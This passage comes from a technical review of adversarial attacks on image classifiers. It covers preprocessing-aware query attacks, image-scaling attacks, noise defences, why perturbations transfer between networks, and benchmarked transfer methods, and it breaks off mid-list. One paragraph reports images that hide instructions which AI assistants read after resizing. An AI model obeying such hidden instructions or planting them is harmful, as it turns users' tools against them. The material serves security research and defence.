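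Knowing the preprocessing step helped the attacker less when that step was compression by a neural network. With one such compressor, it reduced the length of the image change from 25.1 to 15.8 for the untargeted HopSkipJump attack, but only from 78.6 to 75.8 for the targeted QEBA attack.

Chains of preprocessors were also harder to overcome. When the system resized images from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped them to 224 and rounded them to 8 bits, targeted QEBA needed 122.4 if the attacker didn't know these steps and 97.9 if the attacker did, compared with 19.1 on the classifier alone. The abstract's statement that informed attacks "recover the same efficacy" as attacks on the model alone holds for cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, but not for every pipeline in the paper.

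### Finding out what the system does

An attacker can learn which preprocessor a system uses from its labels, provided that preprocessor is on the attacker's list of candidates. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on ten randomly chosen ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a public repository of models. Identifying a crop took 52 queries on average, and identifying a JPEG quality setting took 70. Identifying a resize took 632 when they allowed any size from 200 to 800 pixels, but only about 49 when they considered only common sizes and methods. The attacker has to identify the preprocessor only once per system, whereas the attack used 5,000 queries for every image.

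An attacker who can't query the system beforehand has to prepare for several possible preprocessing steps. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. They gave the attacker full access to a face-recognition network but not to the software that finds and crops the face. One attack, with a budget of 8 steps, always stopped the system from recognising a person when the attacker had planned for the cropping software in use. With different software, its success rate fell to 22%.

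Changing the resizing method made little difference in these tests. Computing the perturbation over nine random crops and resizings at each step, as in EOT, improved success against unfamiliar preprocessing by up to 27%.

Unexpected compression also weakens attacks on newer kinds of systems. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that decide where to click on a computer screen. JPEG compression or a slight blur, which the attack was not designed to handle, cut its targeted success rate below 5%.

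### Images that turn into other images

The pixels that resizing discards also allow a different kind of attack, in which the classifier makes no mistake. An image-scaling attack changes a large picture so that it looks the same to a person but becomes a different picture when the system shrinks it. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) gave an early description of this attack. In an example from *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020), a photograph of a cat becomes a photograph of a dog when TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, shrinks it, and the classifier correctly labels the result as a dog.

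The attacker solves the same problem as in the last step of the informed attack, except that z is now an unrelated picture. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size but nothing about the classifier, so even a perfectly robust classifier offers no protection.

Quiring and colleagues traced the weakness to the pixels' unequal influence on the resized image. Bilinear resizing computes each new pixel from a window two pixels wide. When a 1,024-pixel image shrinks to 224, these windows lie 4.57 pixels apart, so only about 19% of the original pixels affect the result. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the share is about 5%. Area scaling averages over all the pixels, so an attacker cannot exploit this unequal influence. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) lists it as a way to prevent these attacks.

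A defence that prevents an image from turning into another one when it is scaled can still let an attacker hide a small perturbation. Gao and colleagues tested five defences against image-scaling attacks and found that four still allowed a stronger query attack. One of the four replaces each influential pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. To turn part of a cat into part of a dog, the attacker has to change that median a lot, which can require altering half of the neighbourhood. An adversarial perturbation only has to change the median slightly, so the attacker can alter far fewer pixels. The defence that withstood the attack replaces each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour, which gives all the pixels equal influence on average.

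Gao and colleagues also attacked Tencent's commercial image-analysis service, using only its labels. They tried 100 ImageNet photographs with 3,000 queries each, costing $1.18 per photograph. Within the same budget, adjusted for image size, ordinary HopSkipJump succeeded on 21.8% of them, and the version that exploited resizing succeeded on 51.7%.

Researchers have since made images containing written instructions that users don't see but AI assistants can read after the image is resized, as in Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025). In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 58.75% for such images on four commercial models.

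### Random noise

A preprocessor that adds fresh random noise to every image poses a different problem, because the same query can produce different answers. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, report that even faint noise can stop most query attacks while hardly affecting the classifier's accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier findings that a little noise hinders all current label-only attacks.

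The noise disrupts the comparisons these attacks rely on. Ilyas and colleagues' attack, for example, estimates a slope from the scores of two almost identical images. If the system adds stronger noise of its own to both images, the difference between their scores mostly reflects that noise. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that the protection depends on the ratio between the system's noise and the attacker's changes. The attacker can respond with larger changes, and Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work, including Byun and colleagues' paper, overestimated the protection from faint noise by ignoring this. But larger changes make the slope estimate less accurate. Without any defence, making them five times as large raised the failure rate of Ilyas and colleagues' attack on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%.

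The attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers. Qin and colleagues tested this with a fixed total of 10,000 queries. Averaging ten answers cut Square Attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1%. It raised the failure rate of Ilyas and colleagues' attack from 76.2% to 78.1%, because fewer queries were left for changing the image.

Qin and colleagues also tested attacks tuned to the defence. Noise of about 5 steps lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from 74.9% to 73.0%, but Square Attack still succeeded on about 90% of images and Ilyas and colleagues' attack on about 75%. Noise protected an adversarially trained network more, raising Square Attack's failure rate from 15.9% to 38.6%.

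HopSkipJump is especially sensitive to wrong answers because it finds the boundary by repeatedly halving a gap, and one wrong label can send the search into the wrong half. If 5% of labels are wrong, a 15-query search has a 46% chance of receiving no wrong labels. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits by randomly replacing a share of the labels it returned. Their attack, also called PopSkipJump, estimates how noisy the answers are near the boundary and makes as many queries as that noise requires. The table gives the median perturbation, scaled for image size.

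| Wrong labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested PopSkipJump against random noise, random cropping and resizing, and randomly switching off parts of the network. The attack needed more queries, and strong randomness could raise the number to a million, but it still found perturbations about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the same classifier without a defence. These tests covered only small images, from the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but they contradict the claim that noise impedes every label-only attack.

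*Random Logit Scaling*, another defence of this kind from 2026, randomly rescales the scores that a classifier returns. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the top label, so the defence can mislead an attack that uses scores but not one that uses only labels.

A defense that withstands query attacks may still fail against an attacker who has the classifier's weights. Such an attacker can average over the noise without querying the system by using EOT, which defeated Xie and colleagues' random resizing.

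## Why would an image that fools one classifier fool another, and why does it often fail to?

A transfer attack does not require the target classifier's weights or outputs, so hiding scores or limiting queries does not stop it. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their adversarial examples also fooled networks that had a different number of layers, started from different weights, or were trained on separate images. They concluded that adversarial examples do not come merely from overfitting to one network or one training set.

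A year later Goodfellow and colleagues reported that networks often agree on the wrong label too. They proposed that trained networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Such a classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, so a perturbation that exploits one network's weights should work on others. They acknowledged that this does not explain every shared mistake. Both teams had worked mainly with small images.

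### How similar the two gradients have to be

Suppose an attacker runs FGSM on a surrogate, which adds ε·sign(g) to the image, where g is the gradient of the surrogate's loss. If the victim's margin m changes roughly in proportion to the pixel values, the attack transfers when the drop it causes exceeds that margin:

−ε × (the sum of sign(gⱼ) × vⱼ over all pixel values j) > m

Here vⱼ is the change in the victim's margin when pixel value j rises by one step. Changing a pixel value in the direction given by the surrogate's gradient helps the attack if it pushes the victim toward a misclassification, and hurts the attack if it pushes the other way.

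Suppose an image has 150,528 values, the victim's margin is 3, and every vⱼ is either +0.00004 or −0.00004. With the victim's own gradient, each step of budget lowers the margin by 150,528 × 0.00004, or about 6, so half a step is enough. If the surrogate's gradient has the right sign for 52% of the values and the wrong sign for 48%, most of the changes cancel, leaving 4% of the full effect, or 0.24 per step. The attack then needs about 12.5 steps, which is 25 times the smallest white-box budget but still within a budget of 16/255.

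| Values with the right sign | Share of the effect that remains | Budget needed, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 55% | 10% | 5 |
| 52% | 4% | 12.5 |
| 51% | 2% | 25 |
| 50.5% | 1% | 50 |

Half a step is a realistic budget for a white-box attack. In the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, HopSkipJump fooled ResNet-50 with changes of about that size. Agreement of 52% is far more than chance would produce, because the signs of two unrelated gradients would agree at 50% of the values, typically give or take 0.13 percentage points. Two networks would reach 52% if they shared a reason for the sign at 4% of the values and agreed by chance at half of the rest.

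### Nearly perpendicular gradients

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, compared the gradients of five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, GoogLeNet and VGG-16). They measured the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The averages for different pairs of networks ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, so they described the gradients as almost perpendicular. They took this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, at least for ImageNet.

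Yet their untargeted attacks transferred well. Depending on the pair of networks, the victim mislabelled between 61% and 95% of the 100 test images.

The example above helps reconcile these two results. When all entries of the gradients have the same size, the cosine equals the share of the effect that remains, so cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 require changes of roughly 12 to 50 steps. Liu and colleagues' perturbations changed pixel values by a root mean square of about 23 steps, which is more than most later studies allow. When they kept the change below 2 steps, the images transferred poorly. A cosine of 0.02 is also several times larger than the typical cosine between two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions, which is about 0.003 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative.

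The arithmetic is only a rough guide because real networks do not respond linearly over such distances. Liu and colleagues moved one image further and further along VGG-16's gradient and recorded the label ResNet-152 gave it at each step. The label switched from right to wrong and back more than once before it stayed wrong.

They also mapped where the five networks changed their labels for a photograph of an anemone fish. The map was a flat slice through the space of images, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. The five networks' boundaries lay close together, and were nearer to the photograph along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. VGG-16 also had a small pocket of wrong labels that the other networks lacked, so an attack that stops in such a pocket fools only the surrogate. The map covers only one photograph, but it illustrates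 how networks' gradients can differ at the original image while their boundaries further out nearly coincide.

### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

Targeted attacks, by contrast, rarely transferred. With perturbations of about the same size, the victim model returned the attacker's chosen label for only 0–4% of Liu and colleagues' images, and larger perturbations did not help.

For a chosen label to transfer, its class has to score higher than the other 999 on both networks. Suppose a victim scores a photograph 10 for "Labrador retriever", 8 for "golden retriever" and 1 for "aeroplane". An attacker aims for "aeroplane" on a surrogate, and the part of the attack that carries over to the victim lowers the "Labrador retriever" score by 3 and raises the "aeroplane" score by 3. The scores are now 7, 8 and 4, so the victim labels the photograph "golden retriever", which is wrong but is not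 the label the attacker chose.

Networks do share some wrong labels when the attacker doesn't choose the label. When untargeted examples made on VGG-16 fooled both networks in a pair, the two gave the same wrong label 13–40% of the time, depending on the pair. Random choices among 999 labels would almost never match. For the targeted tests, Liu and colleagues picked labels far in meaning from the correct one. An untargeted attack probably pushes an image towards a class that both networks already tend to confuse with the correct one, while a targeted attack has to push it towards a class that neither network would otherwise choose.

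*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) treats real classifiers as different approximations of an ideal classifier that responds only to an image's meaning. It derives a bound on targeted transfer from the target class's margin on that ideal classifier. In this theory, the attacker's chosen label transfers more readily if the altered image contains real evidence for it. Nobody can observe the ideal classifier, so the bound depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

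Liu and colleagues also tried their images on Clarifai's commercial service, knowing neither its network nor its training data. They sent it 200 untargeted and 200 targeted examples, half of each computed on VGG-16 and half on an ensemble of four networks at once. Most of the untargeted examples misled the service. The targeted ones gave these results:

| Surrogate | Labels unrelated to the correct one | Labels close to the target |
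|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% |

Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether a label was close to the target. The images made on four networks also had larger perturbations, about 31 steps compared with 24, which may explain part of their advantage.

### Shared directions

If many directions of change to an image fooled one network, some would probably fool other networks too, and transfer would be common. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested this idea by counting such directions in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They proved that if a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the gradient's full effect to succeed, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have that much effect. An attacker allowed a perturbation 25 times the minimum ℓ2 size needed to fool the network requires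 only 1/25 of the full effect, and so has up to 625 such directions.

That figure assumes a linear response, so Tramèr and colleagues checked how many directions worked in practice, using handwritten digits and an ℓ2 budget of 5. Fully connected networks are simple networks in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

| Surrogate and victim | Directions that fooled the surrogate | Directions that also fooled the victim |
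|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional networks | 15.18 | 2.24 |

These are averages per image. More than half of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks, but only about 15% did between the convolutional ones. Random mixtures of the directions that worked on the surrogate still fooled the convolutional victim 63% of the time.

They also measured how far apart the networks' boundaries were. In most directions, the boundaries of two classifiers were closer to each other than to the original image. In one comparison, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and an ordinary victim's boundary was 0.32 farther. For an adversarially trained victim, the gap was 0.63, still easily covered by a budget of 5. An attack that stopped at the surrogate's boundary would often fall short of the victim's.

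Close boundaries only partly explain transfer, because they don't explain why separate training runs put boundaries in similar places. The data is part of the reason. Tramèr and colleagues built a perturbation without any surrogate, from the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7. Shifting each digit slightly toward the other class along this difference cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. Any classifier that separates the two digits has to respond to that difference to some extent.

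The same paper contains a case where transfer fails. A linear and a quadratic classifier (one that can multiply pairs of pixel values) both told 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. Tramèr and colleagues then artificially altered two central pixels so that they had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic classifier could compute it.

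Both classifiers remained easy to fool, the linear one through ordinary changes to the digit and the quadratic one through changes to the mark, but neither attack worked on the other classifier. Two classifiers that rely on different signals in the image can therefore both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples.

### Signals that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real networks do rely on many of the same signals. A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish two properties:

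- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that its value tends to match the label.
- A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for every image.

A faint pattern of alternating pixels could be useful without being robust. If it occurred slightly more often in photographs of cats than of dogs, a network would gain accuracy by detecting it, but an attacker could reverse it with a tiny change. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so separate networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the pattern, and a perturbation that reverses it should fool all of them.

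They tested whether perturbations contain such signals with an unusual training set:

1. Take a training image, for example a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store the image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the result.

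Every label in this set looks wrong to a person, but the new network still reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one would have learned nothing from them about real cats. In a related experiment, the training images were rebuilt from the features that an ordinary network used, and networks with other architectures could also learn from these images.

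This is good evidence that some perturbations carry information that several networks can use, but it does not cover all adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit useful features. If their explanation of transfer is right, such examples should transfer poorly.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes the sharp division between fragile and robust features. It argues that both draw on the same underlying patterns, and uses this connection to build targeted attacks that transfer well.

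Two networks can represent these signals differently inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that give identical outputs for every image but encode the image differently in their inner layers. Any change to the pixels therefore has the same effect on both outputs, but a change made directly to one network's inner layer generally has a different effect when copied to the other. If the second encoding is a random rotation of the first, the copied change is as likely to help the classifier as to harm it, and its typical effect shrinks as the layer gets larger.

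They then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Targeted perturbations of the pixels worked nearly as well on new networks as on those used to compute them, while perturbations of inner layers mostly failed to transfer. The setting favoured transfer because the networks shared an architecture and training data, and because the perturbations could be large. The smallest ℓ∞ limit was 0.25, compared with the commonly used 8/255, or about 0.03.

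### Smooth surrogates and overfitted attacks

Some surrogates are better than others even when all of them learn from similar data. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) starts from a first-order formula like the one above, but for an ℓ2 attack:

increase in the victim's loss ≈ ε × (length of the victim's gradient) × (cosine between the two gradients)

The first factor after ε depends only on the victim, so a victim with a large gradient is easier to fool whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The second factor measures how well the surrogate stands in for the victim. The paper adds a third quantity, which is how much the surrogate's loss at a given image varies when the attacker retrains the surrogate on a different sample of the data. If the loss varies a lot, the attack has probably found a weak spot that exists only in that surrogate.

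The experiments covered linear classifiers, small neural networks and other methods on two handwritten digits, 8 and 9, with separate training images for surrogate and victim. Gradient alignment was a good predictor of how similar the perturbations for two classifiers would be. Simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates (trained with a larger penalty on large weights) produced attacks that transferred better, because their loss was smoother and changed less with the training sample. This held even with a fifth of the training data. The simpler classifiers were also harder to fool as victims, because their gradients were smaller. All the classifiers were much smaller than an ImageNet network, so the cosines that Liu and colleagues measured are a better guide to large networks.

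An attack can also overfit to its surrogate, much as a network can overfit to its training data. Each extra step of an iterative attack fits the image to finer details of the surrogate, and much of that detail is specific to the surrogate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the kinds of adversarial examples that are hardest to resist through adversarial training are also less likely to transfer. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues' iterative attack fooled the surrogate every time, while the surrogate still labelled up to 5% of images correctly after a single large step along its gradient, but the single step fooled other networks about as well as the iterative attack or better.

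Stopping too early can also prevent transfer, because the image may cross the surrogate's boundary but not the victim's. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) compared two iterative attacks on Inception v3, VGG19 and ResNet-50. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, fooled the other networks on 6–17% of images. PGD, with a budget of 8 steps, fooled them on 14–42%.

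High transfer rates can also be meaningless. Lindqvist applied the same number, 8, to Inception v3 without adjusting for its input range of −1 to 1. The attack replaced the photographs with noise, so every label the other networks gave counted as a mistake.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks from the mid-2010s. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that transfer to newer architectures is harder. They ran plain ten-step PGD on a ResNet-50, using 500 images that all the networks labelled correctly before the attack.

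| Victim | Type | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | Convolutional | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 8.8% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 6.8% | 3.6% | 0% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0% |

One likely reason for the low rates on transformers is that they combine pixels differently from convolutional networks. An attack on a convolutional network can rely on fine local patterns that suit the network's small filters. A vision transformer weights the pixels within its patches differently, so the same patterns may cancel out. The alternating pattern in the earlier toy classifier similarly lost its effect when the pixels no longer lined up with the weights.

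ConvNeXt-B is also convolutional but resisted almost as well as Swin-B, so the type of network does not fully explain the difference. Attacks can also fail to transfer between networks with the same architecture. At 4/255, PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and the reverse attack succeeded on 5.6%.

Adversarial training seems to make networks more alike in what can fool them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped which pixel values noticeably affected each network's loss, and in which direction. The maps had almost no overlap between ordinary networks but did overlap between adversarially trained ones, even across architectures. The pattern is the same for transfer rates measured as a share of white-box success rates. At 4/255, PGD fooled the adversarially trained networks on about 30% of images with full access and on 5.8% by transfer. The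 transfer rate was therefore about a fifth of the white-box rate, compared with under 3% of it for the ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate.

This agrees with the feature explanation, because adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile signals and leaves it to rely on signals connected with the visible object. Such a network can also be a good surrogate for attacking ordinary networks. At a budget of 16/255, PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the four ordinary networks on 78.5% of images on average, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that changes this large may damage the image instead of exploiting a weakness that the networks share. Low rates for plain PGD also understate what an attacker can do, because an attack designed for transfer raised the ResNet-50 surrogate's average to 71.9%.

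### Predicting the result for one image

An attacker cannot tell from an average transfer rate whether a particular image will work. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the example of someone who wants to get past an airport's face-recognition system undetected. Even an 80% chance of success would be too low, because the attacker gets only one attempt. They argue that such attackers cannot rely on transfer at all.

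An experiment to test this gave the attacker almost everything except the victim's weights. One surrogate and 100 victims shared an architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. The attacker used HopSkipJump to make 100 adversarial examples from each original image and tried every one on every victim.

| Images | Original images | Average untargeted transfer | Average targeted transfer |
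|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 8% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36% | 23% |

The averages hid large differences between images. A few digits produced examples that fooled most of the victim classifiers, while the majority produced examples that fooled few or none. On CIFAR-10, different perturbations of the same photograph could fool different sets of victims.

Katzir and Elovici then repeated the CIFAR-10 attack on a second surrogate, again changing only the starting weights. The two surrogates' examples had the same outcome in 80% of untargeted cases and 82% of targeted ones, but mostly because both had failed. After they excluded examples that fooled no victim, agreement dropped to 27% and 14%. Results from one surrogate were therefore a poor guide to results from another.

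How well an image fooled one type of classifier was also a poor predictor of how well it fooled a different type. Katzir and Elovici tested the handwritten digits on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The average transfer rate rose from 8% to 74%, but an example's success on the networks correlated only weakly with its success on the forests (0.24).

Gupta and colleagues go further than these tests support when they conclude that prediction is "practically impossible". HopSkipJump leaves its images just past the surrogate's boundary, where a small difference between two networks determines whether the attack transfers. Their networks also differed only in random seed, and attacks with a much larger budget transferred between them almost without loss. An attacker could also choose which image to perturb. For the digits, transfer rates varied far less between perturbations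 of the same image (a standard deviation of 0.02) than across all the examples (0.18), so an attacker who trained several networks of their own could pick out the digits that transfer best. That would improve the odds against a similar victim, but the random forest results show how little it may reveal about an unfamiliar one.

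## How often do attacks transfer in the laboratory, and what raises the rate?

Transfer rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different images, networks and limits on pixel changes. In their February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 photographs from a standard ImageNet-compatible set. Each attack could change every pixel value by up to 16 out of 255. Most attacks used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Untargeted attacks ran for ten iterations and targeted ones for 300.

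The table shows how often each classifier mislabelled the images after two basic untargeted attacks. The last five rows are defences. NRP and HGD are networks designed to remove the perturbation before classification. Randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with an image-generating model.

| Classifier | Type | FGSM | I-FGSM |
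|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | Convolutional | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | Convolutional | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception v3 | Convolutional | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| Swin | Transformer | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| Visformer | Transformer | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| PiT | Transformer | 14.1% | 11.7% |
| ViT | Transformer | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| Adversarially trained network | Defence | 40.0% | 39.7% |
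| NRP | Defence | 53.1% | 42.3% |
| Randomised smoothing | Defence | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| DiffPure | Defence | 15.8% | 8.7% |
| HGD | Defence | 8.8% | 5.9% |

I-FGSM fooled the surrogate twice as often as FGSM did, but it fooled every other classifier less often. This matches the overfitting described in the previous section. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) also attributes I-FGSM's poor transfer to overfitting.

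The 40% success rate against the adversarially trained network is probably close to that network's ordinary error rate, so it does not mean that these attacks beat the defence. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, apparently including those the network would have given to the unaltered photograph, and even the weakest untargeted attacks score 38–40%.

### What an attacker can change

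*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) covers most of the proposed improvements with one formula:

maximise the average over T of ℓ(f(T(x + δ)), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, T is a random transformation of the image, ℓ is the loss and f is the surrogate, which the attacker may have modified. This is almost the same objective as in EOT, but the perturbation also has to work on a different classifier. The attacker can change the transformations, the loss or the surrogate, or use a better method to search for the maximum.

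The next table gives benchmark scores for examples of each choice. All the attacks listed below MI-FGSM also use momentum, so MI-FGSM is the right baseline for their scores.

| Attack | What it changes | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Nothing | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Search: momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| MEF | Search: flat maxima | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
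| DIM | Transformation: resizing and padding | 71.0% | 27.5% | 41.4% |
| BSR | Transformation: shuffled and rotated blocks | 96.8% | 54.3% | 44.8% |
| OPS | Transformation: random chains and noise | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |
| FIA | Loss: internal features | 71.2% | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| BFA | Loss: internal features | 94.1% | 52.7% | 44.6% |
| SGM | Surrogate: altered gradient | 73.2% | 18.9% | 41.3% |
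| DRA | Surrogate: further training | 96.8% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| Plain ensemble | Surrogate: four networks | 100% (a surrogate) | 32.2% | 43.4% |

### Momentum

MI-FGSM keeps a running total of the gradients and moves each pixel value according to the sign of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The factor μ sets how much of the old total the attack keeps, and many papers set it to 1. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, stops a single large gradient from dominating the total.

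Suppose the rescaled gradient for one pixel value is +3, −1, +3, −1 and +3 over five steps, in arbitrary units. I-FGSM uses only the sign of the current gradient, so the value goes up, down, up, down and up, and ends one step above where it started. With momentum (μ = 1), the attack uses the sign of the running total, which is 3, 2, 5, 4 and 7. The total is always positive, so the value rises by five steps. Momentum therefore favours directions that keep raising the loss as the image changes.

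MI-FGSM still moves every pixel value by a full step, however small its total is. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) replaces the sign of the total with the total divided by the largest total that value has reached so far. In the example, the five moves become 1, 0.67, 1, 0.8 and 1 steps, so the attack moves less when the evidence for a direction weakens.

Momentum alone raises the transfer rate on ViT only from 7.5% to 14.5%. VMI-FGSM, which also uses gradients from nearby images to correct each step, reaches 31.9%. Newer methods are not always better, since two later attacks in the same family, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reach 13.2% and 15.1%.

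### Flat maxima

An attack can find an image where the surrogate's loss is very high but drops sharply if the image changes slightly. Another classifier's loss will rarely peak in exactly the same place. RAP, an attack of this family, therefore looks for an image whose loss stays high even after the worst small change n:

maximise over x′ the minimum over n of L(x′ + n, y), subject to ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ

Suppose one candidate image has a loss of 9 on the surrogate, but a small change to the image can reduce the loss to 1. A second candidate has a loss of 6, and no small change can reduce it below 5. I-FGSM would select the first image and RAP the second. If the victim's loss has roughly the same shape as the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, the first image may have a loss of only 1 on the victim, while the second still has a loss of at least 5.

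This also steers the attack away from small regions where the classifier gives a wrong label, like the one Liu and colleagues found on VGG-16, because a small change moves an image out of such a region.

RAP fools ViT on 23.8% of images. MEF has a similar objective but samples nearby images to approximate the worst change, and it reuses gradients from one part of the calculation in the other. MEF fools ViT on 68.4% of images, the highest rate among attacks that change only the search.

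### Random transformations

DIM, the first attack in this group, resizes the image at random and pads it before computing each gradient. As Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021), in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, point out, most methods in the group fit into the momentum formula with a single change:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(T(xₜ), y) / ‖∇L(T(xₜ), y)‖₁

The invented classifier with alternating weights shows why this can help transfer. Random shifts forced the attacker to rely on the classifier's coarse weights, which took a budget of 26 steps instead of 5. Suppose a second classifier has the same coarse weights but a different fine pattern. A perturbation fitted to the first classifier's fine weights may do nothing to the second, or even strengthen the correct label. A perturbation that uses only the coarse weights fools both, but it needs the larger budget. Transfer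 attacks may need larger budgets than white-box attacks for the same reason.

The choice of image transformation affects how often attacks transfer. Yuan, Zhang and Shan trained a small network to predict the best combination of transformations for a given photograph. They found that scaling was the most effective, and that geometric changes such as resizing, rotation and shearing helped more than changes to brightness, sharpness or saturation. BSR, which cuts the image into blocks, shuffles them and rotates them slightly, has twice DIM's transfer rate on ViT.

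Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested how flexible a geometric change should be. They attacked ResNet-50 and measured the effect on ConViT, a transformer:

| Transformation during the attack | Success on ConViT |
|---|---|
| None (MI-FGSM) | 13.7% |
| Elastic warping | 23.0% |
| Thin-plate warping, which bends the image smoothly | 37.5% |
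| Shifts, rotations, stretching and shearing | 41.3% |
| Change of perspective | 49.3% |

A change of perspective distorts the image as if the camera had moved and keeps straight lines straight. Liang and colleagues suggest that free warping does worse because it breaks up the image's geometric structure and makes the gradients less stable.

The PIA attack moves the corners of the image by up to 30% of its width or height, then computes the perspective transformation that fits the new corners. Moving all four corners independently would almost never produce a simpler change. The calculated chance of getting a parallelogram is about 1 in 70,000. PIA therefore moves all four independently only 40% of the time. Otherwise, it chooses three corners and completes a parallelogram, chooses two and completes a rectangle, or shifts the whole image. At each of its ten steps, the attack averages the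 gradients of 20 transformed copies.

### How OPS works

OPS has the highest average score of the benchmark's untargeted attacks, at 91.2% across the 13 classifiers. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, based it on the idea that transforming the image is equivalent to changing the surrogate. If f is the surrogate and T rotates the image, then f(T(x)) is a slightly different classifier of the unrotated image x. Random transformations can therefore turn one network into many surrogates.

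With its default settings, each step of OPS works as follows:

1. Draw five patterns of random noise. Their limits range from half the perturbation budget to three times the budget.
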